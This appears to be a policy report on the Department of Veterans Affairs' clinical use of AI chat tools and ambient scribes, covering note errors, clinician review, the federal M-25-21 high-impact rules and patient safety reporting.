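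In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the summaries, they both confirmed at least one omission as clinically meaningful. They saw only ten candidates per summary, so the summaries may have had more. The clinicians also disagreed often. Of the 250 candidates, both confirmed 71, and only one confirmed another 70. If two clinicians differ this much about what belongs in a summary, no study can give a single correct omission rate.

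Clinicians also make mistakes in their own notes, so AI drafts should be compared with those. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people. Their best AI runs did better, with about two omissions per note in run 11, but different reviewers had counted the errors in the earlier work. Their own reviewers also checked notes by the company's clinicians and found slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than in GPT-4's notes.

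Results in other comparisons also depend on the task. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries and found the AI's about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 96 percent of the physicians' summaries and 85 percent of the AI's. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, by contrast, blinded reviewers gave AI the higher scores for accuracy and completeness. That task was to summarize a patient in one line, and a model can read a long chart that an emergency room doctor has no time to finish.

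The closest evidence from VA concerns ambient AI scribes. VHA researchers had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes on the same five simulated visits, and the human notes scored higher every time, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). None of these studies tested VA GPT or Copilot Chat on VA patients' records.

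### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Nieberg also reported that VA replied to the January memo by saying that AI is only "a support tool" and that staff make every decision about care. The OIG reported nothing that contradicts this, but an error in a note can still mislead the staff who make those decisions. In the invented blood pressure example, a person made every decision, and the veteran could still have been given a higher dose without good reason.

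The reply is reassuring only if someone corrects the draft before it enters the record. The person who signs the note is best placed to do this because they remember the visit, while a colleague who reads it months later has nothing to compare it with. Review works only if clinicians can recognize the errors and look for them. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use ambient AI, argues that the published evidence addresses neither condition. A few experiments bear on whether clinicians can recognize errors, but they are small or only indirectly relevant.

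The most direct evidence comes from emergency medicine. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one hallucination and six omissions. The draft with the hallucination described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the error, and the least experienced left it in.

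The researchers compared the omissions with what the same six physicians had written without AI. In 21 of 36 cases, the physician had left out the same item. The researchers took this to mean that the missing details were not very important. It could also mean that doctors and the model tend to miss the same things, in which case a doctor's review would not restore them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment with much more worrying results. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

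These figures do not apply directly to notes. The radiologists had to interpret an ambiguous image, while a clinician checking a note usually knows whether an examination took place. The experiment is more relevant when a chat tool suggests an assessment or plan, because the clinician, like the radiologists, is then making a judgment with an answer already on the screen.

Clinicians also tend to stay close to a draft they start from. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, which tested an older version of GPT-4, found that physicians' edited replies to patients were closer to the AI drafts than to the replies they wrote from scratch. Left unedited, 7.1 percent of the drafts could have put the patient at risk, most often because they didn't tell the patient to seek urgent care.

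*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares the drafts clinicians used with those they discarded. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 they used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded, which suggests that clinicians recognize many bad drafts. But a few kinds of omission, including failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. These differences were at most about one percentage point (one or two of the 132 drafts), so they only weakly suggest that reviewers miss omissions more easily than other errors.

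Better evidence shows that review helps when people spend time on it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Many of those errors were presumably garbled words, which are easier to see than a missing symptom. The same paper reports that clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft, which would add up to more than an hour a day at 15 notes.

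In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41 percent of the 141 who used AI scribes said they corrected nearly all their AI notes, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Some of the second group may have made few corrections because their drafts were good. A survey cannot show how many errors either group missed.

By a rough calculation using the error rates from Asgari and colleagues, 100 notes signed under a policy that relies on clinician review could still contain about 3 major hallucinations and 32 major omissions. This assumes that clinicians remove five of every six major hallucinations, as in the emergency department, and restore half of the major omissions, which is a guess. Better prompts would lower both numbers, and hurried review would raise them. VA has measured neither its error rate nor how many errors its clinicians catch, so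 it does not know how much protection their review provides.

Software could help clinicians find omissions by listing details to check. *OmitEHR* describes a system that ranks facts from the patient's record that a summary may have missed. For 56 percent of its suggestions, at least one of two clinicians agreed, compared with 33 percent for a method that used a general-purpose AI model to find the gaps. Clinicians would still have to dismiss many false alarms, but that is quicker than rereading the whole record.

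## Why VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact

Federal policy requires agencies to test AI systems that they classify as high-impact before using them and to monitor them afterward. VA classified neither VA GPT nor Copilot Chat as high-impact, so these requirements did not apply. If they had applied to clinical use of the tools, VA would have had to look for the errors that it has not measured.

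### The federal rule for high-impact AI

The policy is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent to agency heads on April 3, 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things, including human health and safety, civil rights, and access to critical government services (Vought, 2025).

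Vought does not define "a principal basis" further, but he says AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. In a footnote, he adds that AI can play a part in a sensitive area such as health care without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. The classification therefore depends on how much a decision relies on the output, even when a person makes the decision.

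M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The health care category covers "patient diagnosis, risk assessment, or treatment", the medical functions of devices, the allocation of care in public insurance, and the control of insurance costs. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must document the decision and notify the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification.

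The wording leaves it unclear when the presumption applies. In one section, Vought presumes that every use in a listed category is high-impact and requires the agency to explain any exception. But the list opens by limiting the presumption to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency could therefore decide that a tool is not a principal basis, conclude that the presumption never applied, and leave no written explanation.

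For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results it expects in real use and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the AI's purpose, data, costs and possible effects, get an independent review, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check periodically for harmful effects and for changes in the AI or in how people use it |
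| Training | Train and assess the people who use the AI, with training specific to the system and its use |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Remedies | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use their comments in decisions |

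An agency without access to the underlying model can test a system by sending it queries and examining the output. VA could therefore have tested Copilot Chat on visit transcripts without help from Microsoft.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using AI for that purpose. A chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and cannot delegate the decision. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. VA still called VA GPT a pilot in October 2025, but a tool with 100,000 users could hardly have qualified as limited in scale.

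M-25-21 replaced OMB's March 2024 memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had separate categories for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. An expert quoted by the privacy association IAPP expected the new policy's single category to be much easier for agencies to apply because they would need to make only one determination. Charles Worthington, then VA's chief AI officer, told colleagues in an email published by the ACLU (2025) that the new policy kept many of the old requirements "but slimmed down".

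### How VA filled in its 2025 inventory

Every year, agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI. VA's 2025 inventory, released in late January 2026, has 367 entries. According to MeriTalk, 138 of these were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were in development or acquisition, and the other 72 were retired.

VA classified 215 of the 367 entries as high-impact and 152 as not high-impact, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. VA did not use the third option available to agencies, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", for any entry.

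VA applied the high-impact label to 215 AI uses, almost half of the 445 in the whole government, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data. The Department of Health and Human Services applied it to 2 of its 447 uses. VA also led under the older policy, with 145 of the government's 227 safety- or rights-impacting uses in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). These counts make it harder to attribute the chat tools' status to a general reluctance to use the label.

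The high-impact label does not prove that safeguards exist. For the 445 high-impact uses in the AI Analytics register, agencies reported completed testing for 45 and testing in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318. OMB required answers only for fully deployed uses, so some of those blanks are legitimate.

VA GPT has its own entry, which describes it as a tool for administrative tasks. The entry must be one of the 152, because the OIG reports that VA did not consider the tool high-impact, and VA never used the third answer. The description does not mention that clinicians also used VA GPT to write visit notes.

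VA probably reported Copilot Chat differently, as part of a collective list. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively. These include writing first drafts of documents and summarizing long reports, but none involves patient care. Military Times found Copilot Chat in VA's disclosure among commercial products for very similar support tasks. Collective lists can contain little detail. The one in the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, gives only the use, the product and a rough number of users, with no column for impact.

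OMB required agencies to report high-impact uses individually rather than on the collective list, even when the software was an ordinary commercial product. But someone at VA first had to notice that drafting a clinical note with Copilot Chat was different from drafting a briefing. Otherwise, the clinical use could be listed only under a category meant for office work.

Agencies filling out OMB's inventory form answered a multiple-choice question about whether a use was high-impact, with no field for explaining the answer. M-25-21 required them to publish a justification only when they overrode the presumption that a use was high-impact, and VA did not report doing so for any use. The available explanation therefore comes from what VA's AI leaders told the inspectors.

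### Are the chat tools like search engines?

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that using a chat tool was like using a search engine, and they emphasized the individual user's responsibility. The VA Office of Inspector General called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while VA GPT and Copilot Chat turn their sources into new text, such as a medical record entry based on a visit transcript.

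The analogy works for some uses. A doctor who asks VA GPT about a drug interaction could have typed the same question into Google. Hospitals let doctors use Google without testing it first and expect them to judge what they find. It would be odd to require an impact assessment only when the doctor asks VA GPT.

A search engine shows where its information comes from, so a doctor can open the page and judge it. Neither chat tool had web search during the OIG's review, so VA was asking users to take responsibility for answers while giving them less to check those answers against than a search engine would have.

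The analogy to search fails for visit notes. If a doctor misreads a search result, the mistake usually stays with that doctor until it leads to a decision. A mistake in a note also reaches colleagues, who cannot take responsibility for checking an AI draft if they do not know there was one.

VA's classification of another chatbot also weakens the argument. The chatbot on VA.gov helps veterans find information, complete tasks and reach support services, according to Military Times, and VA classifies it as high-impact. That chatbot is closer to a search engine than to a tool that writes medical notes. VA may have had a separate reason, since veterans use it without a professional to check its answers and could miss out on a service because of a mistake. Still, resembling a search engine was evidently not enough to keep the chatbot out of the high-impact category.

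### The best case for VA's decision

VA had better arguments than the search engine analogy. The federal rule applies to uses, and a general-purpose chat tool has no single use. Most of what VA employees do with VA GPT may be harmless, such as rewriting emails and preparing performance reviews. If VA classified the whole tool as high-impact, the seven practices would apply to all of these uses, and testers would have no obvious task to evaluate. They could measure how often VA GPT omits an allergy from a visit note, but that would reveal little about how well it rewrites emails.

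VA could also argue that an AI-drafted note is not a principal basis for any decision. In the invented blood pressure visit, the nurse practitioner had made her decisions before she opened VA GPT, and the tool only recorded them. She could correct the draft, and she was responsible for the result once she signed it. VA's reply to the January memo, that AI only supports clinicians, fits this argument. Vought's footnote about AI that contributes to a process without being a principal basis for its outcome fits it too. The list of health care uses presumed to be high-impact names diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, but not documentation.

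The OIG's report does not fully answer these arguments. It quotes the definition and the presumed uses but does not examine when a draft becomes a principal basis for a decision. It also omits that the list of presumed uses opens with the same condition.

The June report also misquotes M-25-21 as requiring risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risks from its use". Vought wrote of the anticipated risk from the AI's "intended use", in a sentence about avoiding unnecessary burdens on agencies. The omitted word "intended" helps VA's case, because the stated purpose of VA GPT was administrative.

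VA can hardly call clinical use unintended, because its own AI offices gave staff instructions for using the tools in clinical documentation. Vought also applies the list of presumed high-impact categories to the "use or expected use" of AI, and VA had good reason to expect clinical use by the time it published its inventory.

### Which clinical uses meet the definition

VA's own practice conflicts with the argument that the chat tools are not high-impact because a clinician checks the draft. VA classifies Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note, as high-impact, and in 2024 it gave the scribe the equivalent labels under the older policy, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. A clinician reviews the scribe's draft too, so if review keeps a drafted note from being a principal basis for decisions, the scribe should not be high-impact either.

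Military Times describes another high-impact tool besides the scribe. It uses information from veterans' records to fill in draft answers on toxic exposure forms for employees who process benefit claims. VA reports that the tool was 98.12 percent accurate and assisted with more than 181,000 forms. Like a chat tool that summarizes a patient's record, it turns existing records into text that an employee then works from.

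VA could also make its classifications consistent by deciding that it had been too strict with the scribe. That would require a written determination and a published justification, at least if VA reads the presumption broadly. It seems more likely that VA overlooked the risk of clinicians drafting notes with a general-purpose tool, even though it had recognized that risk in a product built to write them.

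Applying the definition to each use separately gives different answers:

| Use of a chat tool | What depends on the output | Is it high-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an email about a meeting | Nothing that affects health | No |
| Drafting a visit note | Little during the visit, but colleagues may later base treatment on the note | Arguably |
| Summarizing a long record for a clinician who will not read the original | The clinician's understanding of the patient | Probably |
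| Suggesting a diagnosis or treatment | Possibly the diagnosis or treatment itself | Yes, if the clinician gives the suggestion substantial weight |

The visit note is the hardest case because it probably was not a principal basis for the nurse practitioner's own decisions, but it could be one for the colleague who relies on it to raise the dose four weeks later. The definition does not require that the same person run the AI and make the decision. M-25-21 also counts it as a risk from AI when the people involved do not know that AI influenced a decision.

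VA could reply that the colleague relied on a signed medical note, not on AI output. That is reasonable if the nurse practitioner checked the draft carefully, but much weaker if she skimmed it. So whether a drafted note is high-impact depends partly on how well clinicians review drafts.

The case for the high-impact label is stronger for summaries, because clinicians often want them so that they do not have to read the whole record. The OIG found prompts for summaries in the prompt-sharing app, but it does not report whether clinicians used the summaries to make decisions or only to prepare documents. Prompts for notes were more common and are more like the scribe's work, and the OIG based its comparison on them.

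If any of these uses are high-impact, VA had until April 3, 2026, to document the seven practices for them, waive the practices it could not meet, or stop those uses. Press secretary Quinn Slaven told Military Times that VA discontinues any high-impact use it cannot bring into compliance. VA could have stopped the use of VA GPT for clinical notes without withdrawing the tool from everyone else. Instead, it set a target of April 2027 for its plans on safeguards for clinical use, a year after the federal deadline.

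The OIG recommended that VHA evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for high-impact tools, such as the scribe, to the chat tools. It did not ask VA to reclassify the chat tools. VHA agreed with the recommendation but did not concede that any clinical use of the chat tools was high-impact.

### How the OIG classified its own use of Copilot Chat

The inspectors used Copilot Chat in preparing the June report and decided that their own use was not high-impact. They explain in an appendix that the OIG's health care inspection teams do not use AI as "the principal basis" for decisions or actions. VA could make essentially the same argument, that the AI only supports people who check its output and make the decisions.

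The wording also makes it easier to conclude that a use of AI is not high-impact. Vought's definition covers AI that is "a principal basis" for a decision, so a decision can have more than one. By asking whether AI was "the" principal basis, the inspectors could exclude a tool that contributed heavily alongside other evidence. Their own use might well fall outside Vought's definition too, but the appendix does not show this.

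An inspector gives Copilot Chat an interview transcript and gets back a summary, much as a clinician gives it a visit transcript and gets back a note. An omission could mislead either one. An error in the inspector's summary would affect health less directly than one in a clinician's note, which can affect the next appointment. The error in the summary would have to survive into a report and then influence how VA treats patients.

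The OIG also had controls that VA's clinicians lacked. Its staff must fill out a questionnaire before starting any new use of AI, according to VA OIG's *Compliance Plan for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). A committee of senior leaders and specialists in technology, law and privacy then discusses whether the use is high-impact, and it can later withdraw its approval. Colleagues had also reviewed the inspectors' prompts. As of November 2025, the office had no high-impact determinations or waivers, according to VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting*. The office was still using Copilot Chat to review inspection data in September 2026, according to Graham (2026) in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*.

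These controls do not make the OIG's use any less high-impact, because the definition depends on the role of the output, not the quality of the safeguards. But they show that an agency can apply safeguards to a general-purpose tool without classifying it as high-impact. The OIG overstated the effect of VA's classification in writing that it "precluded" risk management actions. The classification removed the obligation to take those actions, but VA could still test prompts and monitor errors. M-25-21 encourages agencies to develop their own practices and requires them to write a generative AI policy, with safeguards and oversight, within 270 days, whatever the impact of a particular use.

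The OIG's example also supports classifying each use instead of the tool. Copilot Chat can be low-risk for rewording an email but high-risk for summarizing a patient's record, so a single label for the product will be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. OMB's instructions already define a use case as a specific scenario. Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies across the government listed 102 use cases that run on some version of Copilot. VA could have added an entry for drafting clinical notes with its chat tools, classified it as high-impact, and tested a set of approved prompts without changing the rules for office work.

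That distinction would have been harder to enforce than to write down. The scribe does one job, so VA knows what clinicians are using it for. VA GPT accepts both emails and patient histories in the same window, and VA could not tell them apart. To apply different rules to clinical use, VA would have to rely on clinicians to identify it or give them a separate version of the tool.

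## How VA governs Ambient AI Scribe, which does a similar job

### From the exam room to the record

In the invented blood pressure example, the nurse practitioner needed a transcript, and had to write a prompt and copy and paste text, to get a note from VA GPT. With Ambient AI Scribe, she would only have needed to start a recording and check the draft.

The patient has to agree before the provider uses the scribe. Press secretary Quinn Slaven said in Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026) that the provider explains the scribe at the start of the visit, and that the veteran can refuse it or have it turned off at any time. According to a VA notice to patients, opting out does not affect their care or benefits. Markus Williams, a Navy veteran, told Military Times that the nurse "didn't seem too happy" when he said no. Tim King, an Army veteran, said nobody had ever asked him,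 though his clinicians may not have had the scribe yet.

Ambient AI Scribe records the conversation, works out who is speaking and writes a structured note, according to VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System's *Transforming care through conversation VA's Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (2026). The provider reviews, edits and approves the note before it enters the health record. VA typically keeps the audio for no more than 30 days, officials said in ABC15's *VA tests AI program at Prescott clinic*.

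VA also asked for a scribe that lets providers start recording without typing in the patient's details and that inserts the draft into the record without copying and pasting, according to contract notices reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *VA Digital Health Office inks contract for AI-enabled COTS Scribe Solution* (2025). Such a scribe must identify the patient each draft belongs to, which VA GPT does not do. That should make it easier to find AI-drafted notes later. But the VA Office of Inspector General reported in June that VA could not identify records created with AI, and the office made no exception for the scribe.

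### From a competition to a $776 million contract

VA began looking for a scribe in 2023 with the AI Tech Sprint, a competition with one track for visit notes and another for documents from outside doctors. More than 150 teams competed, and each track had a first prize of $300,000, according to Healthcare IT News' *VA awards Abridge and Nuance AI contract to help reduce burnout*. In July 2024 VA announced plans for pilots with Abridge and Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance. Knowtex, a finalist in the competition, later replaced Nuance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*.

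On June 23, 2025, Abridge got a contract worth up to $5.4 million over up to three years. VA published the Knowtex award on July 17, according to GovContractFinder's *Award Notice* (2025). The Abridge pilot was meant to test the scribe in real clinics and find out whether it reduced provider burnout.

VA launched the scribe in October 2025, according to the Military.com article *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025), and the pilot grew to about ten sites. VA wrote in its AI strategy that month that it would expand the scribes if the pilots succeeded. By October 30 it was already asking companies about a much larger contract, according to GovernmentContracts' *DA10--Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2025). VA was planning for the pilots to succeed before it could have had many results, though such an inquiry does not commit an agency to buy anything.

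GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* reported that about 4,000 VA staff were using the scribe around mid-2026. On September 2, acting Chief AI Officer Kimberly McManus said it was available to more than 11,000 providers, according to MeriTalk. The second figure includes everyone who could use the scribe, so comparing the two doesn't show how much use grew over the summer.

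The larger contract followed that month, and Abridge announced that it had won a place on the contract through a distribution partner (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). The contract is capped at $775.72 million over five years, and several vendors can compete for orders from hospitals and regional networks. Abridge says its scribe already runs at more than 75 of VA's 170 medical centers.

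VA asked for up to 4.7 million user-months of licenses, according to Govly's *VA Solicitation for Enterprise Ambient Scribe AI SaaS Solutions* (2026). That would cover about 78,000 users at a time if spread evenly over five years. If VA bought every user-month and spent up to the contract ceiling, it would pay about $165 per user per month, compared with the $1.25 it reported for VA GPT. The higher price includes integration with the health record, technical support, training and reports on how the AI performs.

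### What VA did under each federal practice

Because VA classifies the scribe as high-impact, the seven minimum practices in federal memorandum M-25-21 apply to it. The VA Office of Inspector General wrote that VA "implements corresponding safeguards" and listed all seven. It cites the memorandum and an internal VA page of requirements for the list, but no test results, signed assessment or monitoring data for the scribe. The list is therefore good evidence that VA was required to follow these practices, but much weaker evidence that VA followed them.

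Testing before deployment is the best publicly documented part of VA's governance of Ambient AI Scribe. In the VHA study where human notes scored higher than those of 11 AI scribes, researchers deliberately made some of the five simulated visits hard to hear. Two had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise, and in one a speaker wore a medical mask, according to Federal Practitioner. The gap was widest for a visit about low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3. The humans may have had an advantage because they were not working in a real clinic. The researchers could not discuss individual vendors for contractual reasons, so the study does not show whether VA picked the better scribes.

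VA ran another test in February 2025, four months before it signed with Abridge. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026), 16 specialists saw actors playing patients at VHA's simulation center while two unnamed AI scribes recorded every visit. The specialists rated the notes 36.2 out of 50 on average. They complained of invented examination findings, and of a note that said the patient had no allergies when nobody had asked. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult scenarios, with interpreters and noisy interruptions. The scribes also had no access to the patients' records, which cardiologists considered essential.

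VA therefore knew before the pilot that scribes could make the same kinds of mistakes as the chat tools. M-25-21 requires testing but sets no passing score, and VA has not said publicly whether scribes had to reach one.

Much less is public about the impact assessment. VA told Military Times that every high-impact system must have an assessment and a plan for reducing risks before staff use it. VA has not published the scribe's assessment, so outsiders cannot see which risks it expected or who accepted them. GAO officials told Military Times that "Show me, don't just tell me" is a central principle of AI oversight.

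The most specific account of monitoring comes from a vendor. Chuck Ritter, who manages Abridge's work with VA, said that a national VA team audits a sample of notes and that Abridge consistently ranks first for quality. His account appears in *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review that gives no sample size, error rate or list of competitors. VA awarded pilot contracts to only two companies, so Abridge may have been ranked against only one other. The chat tools still lack an audit like this. VA could settle the question of the scribes' quality by publishing the audit results.

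According to Govly, the new contract requires vendors to provide monitoring, reports, plans for correcting problems and notice of changes.

VA trains clinicians to use the scribe, but public descriptions of the training give few details. Orlando VA Health Care System promised training on proper use and respect for veterans' preferences. The chief of primary care at the Memphis VA told Becker's Hospital Review that every primary care clinician there received training and a license within a month. M-25-21 also calls for assessing users, but neither account mentions testing whether clinicians can find errors in a draft.

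VA relies mainly on clinicians for human oversight. They must approve every note, but VA has not published figures on how many errors they miss. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined the notes that enter the chart after clinicians edit a scribe's draft. The VHA studies scored unedited drafts, so they don't measure how many errors remain after clinicians' review.

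There is no public sign of an appeals process specific to the scribe. ABC15 reports that veterans can refuse the recording and can ask for corrections to their records under VA's existing procedures. Deleting the audio protects their privacy, but a veteran who finds a mistake months later then has no recording to prove what was said.

Clinicians can rate a draft or comment on it inside the note, and Abridge's scientists and VA's contract team use this feedback to adjust the scribe, according to Ritter. Evan Carey, then acting director of the National AI Institute, told a House subcommittee that the pilot would also look at veterans' perceptions and their trust in their care, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. VA officials later described the early feedback as largely positive but gave no figures.

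### Does the scribe help?

VA says the pilots succeeded but does not appear to have published their results. Bayer, in *Minneapolis VA Healthcare System introduces new AI technology*, calls the pilots at ten medical centers successful but gives no measure of success. VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System gives figures under the heading "Proven Benefits", including an average of two minutes saved per appointment, but introduces them as results from health care outside VA.

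A pilot at McLeod Health, a system of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, found a smaller saving. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) reports that the median time clinicians spent on notes fell from 2.8 to 2.0 minutes per appointment. The analysis covered 23 clinicians who used the scribe regularly, and there was no control group. After-hours work also fell, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

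When McLeod was choosing a scribe, reviewers who did not know which vendor's product had written each note ranked one product first for quality. McLeod bought the runner-up because physicians preferred its other features and how it worked with the health record. VA's hospitals and regional networks could face the same choice under the new contract, since the scribe that works best with the health record may not be the most accurate.

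Studies of Abridge in emergency departments have had mixed results, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Morey and colleagues compared Abridge with human scribes across 710 visits. Abridge's notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children, and physicians spent more time in the notes than they did with a human scribe. Most VA clinicians presumably type their own notes, so they have more to gain than doctors who already had a scribe. In a trial with 18 emergency physicians, Webb and colleagues found that Nuance's product scored 39 points and Abridge's 36.5. The difference is small, but VA had originally planned to include Nuance in its pilot.

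*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, another small study, goes against VA's finding that humans write better notes. In 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, the AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate. Busy clinicians leave things out, so a scribe could improve on their usual notes even if it can't match what they write in a simulation. Helen Cooper, a Marine Corps veteran and retired VA nurse, made much the same argument to Military Times, saying she would choose AI over overworked staff who ignore what patients tell them.

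### What VA could apply to the chat tools

The table compares the public evidence on the scribe with what the OIG found about clinical use of the chat tools.

| Safeguard | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Clinicians scored notes from simulated visits | VA did not centrally evaluate prompts or output |
| Impact assessment | Required, but not public | Not required |
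| Ongoing monitoring | VA audits a sample of notes, according to Abridge | No process for tracking errors |
| Training | Training on the scribe itself | General training, presentations and tip sheets |
| Human oversight | The clinician must approve the draft | The user is responsible for checking the output |
| Remedies | Patients can refuse; VA's usual process for correcting records | VA's usual process for correcting records |
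| Feedback | Clinicians comment inside the note, according to Abridge | Staff can post on a Teams discussion site |

VA's approaches to Ambient AI Scribe and the chat tools differ least on human oversight, the safeguard VA emphasizes most when it defends the chat tools. They differ more on testing and monitoring, which VA could use to learn whether clinicians' review is enough.

VA could easily extend some of the scribe's safeguards to chat tools. It could require clinicians to tell patients when they use a chat tool for a note, train clinicians on typical errors with real examples, and write an impact assessment that covers only visit notes.

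The testing used for the scribe would only partly work for VA GPT, because it depends on a fixed task. VA already has recordings of five simulated visits, along with human-written notes for comparison. It could give VA GPT the transcripts, run the 56 note prompts that staff had shared, and have clinicians score the results, which would identify the worst prompts with little effort. But the results would not apply to prompts that clinicians write or change later. This is less of a problem for a scribe, because its vendor controls most of the instructions its model receives.

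Chat tools are harder to monitor than the scribe because an auditor needs to know what went into the tool. With the scribe, VA can compare a note with the recording, at least for the first few weeks. A chat tool user might paste in a full transcript, half of one, or ten years of records. To audit the resulting note, VA would have to save that input and link it to the note. VA could presumably add this function to VA GPT, which it built, but would probably need Microsoft's cooperation to add it to Copilot Chat.

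The scribe also benefits from contracts written for clinical documentation. Each vendor has to report on how its product performs at that task. VA piloted two vendors' products, and the new contract allows for more. Copilot Chat, by contrast, is a general office product that Microsoft can update for reasons unrelated to medicine. VA could repeat its tests after major updates, provided it learns about them.

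The scribe's task may expand. VA told ABC15 that the scribe did not make clinical decisions during the pilot. But the new contract includes clinical decision support in the license price, according to Govly, and the notice for Abridge's pilot contract already allowed for a scribe that recommends diagnoses and referrals. Tests of how well a scribe summarizes a conversation would not show whether its diagnoses are right, so VA would need new tests before turning on those functions.

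## Why the safety reporting system could not detect AI errors

VHA's system for reporting medical mistakes records an error as AI-related only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and writes that down. The OIG's inspectors searched the system for mentions of AI and found none.

### How VHA learns from a mistake

Staff report errors through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, an online database that VHA shares with military hospitals and clinics. Anyone in either organization with a government ID card can file a report, including anonymously, according to the Defense Health Agency (2024), VHA's military partner in the system. Reports range from unsafe conditions and near misses to deaths.

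Each VA hospital has a patient safety manager who accepts or rejects the reports, makes sure someone investigates them and sends feedback to the people who filed them. VHA expects this to take no more than 14 days. Under VHA Directive 1050.01, a regional patient safety officer also reviews all the most serious events and a sample of the others, according to VA OIG's *Improvement in the Patient Safety Program* (2024), an inspection of the VA hospital in Tuscaloosa, Alabama.

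The manager also decides how deeply to investigate. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room*, a study of surgical errors at VA, describes a score from 1 to 3 that combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. The most severe cases get a root cause analysis, in which a team asks a series of "why" questions to find the underlying causes, as the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis* explains. The team then recommends changes to prevent a repeat. Every hospital must complete at least eight safety analyses a year, some of which examine a group of similar events.

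How well this works depends on the people doing it. At Tuscaloosa, inspectors estimated in 2023 that the hospital properly flagged only 33 to 56 percent of falls, medication events and missing patients for root cause analysis. The figure rose to between 85 and 98 percent after a new manager took over. VA OIG still criticized the regional committee, which received counts of events by category without the reasons behind them. In one report the largest category was "delay in treatment or care", but the minutes did not record where or why the delays had happened. A committee working from such counts will not notice a problem that has no category.

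### An invented case of a missing allergy

In this invented case, a 59-year-old veteran sees her VA doctor about knee pain. She mentions that a private clinic gave her amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, last month and she broke out in hives. The doctor pastes the transcript into Copilot Chat and asks for a short note. The draft describes the knee in detail but leaves out the reaction. The doctor signs it without noticing the omission. He had meant to update her allergy list after the visit, but nothing in the note reminds him.

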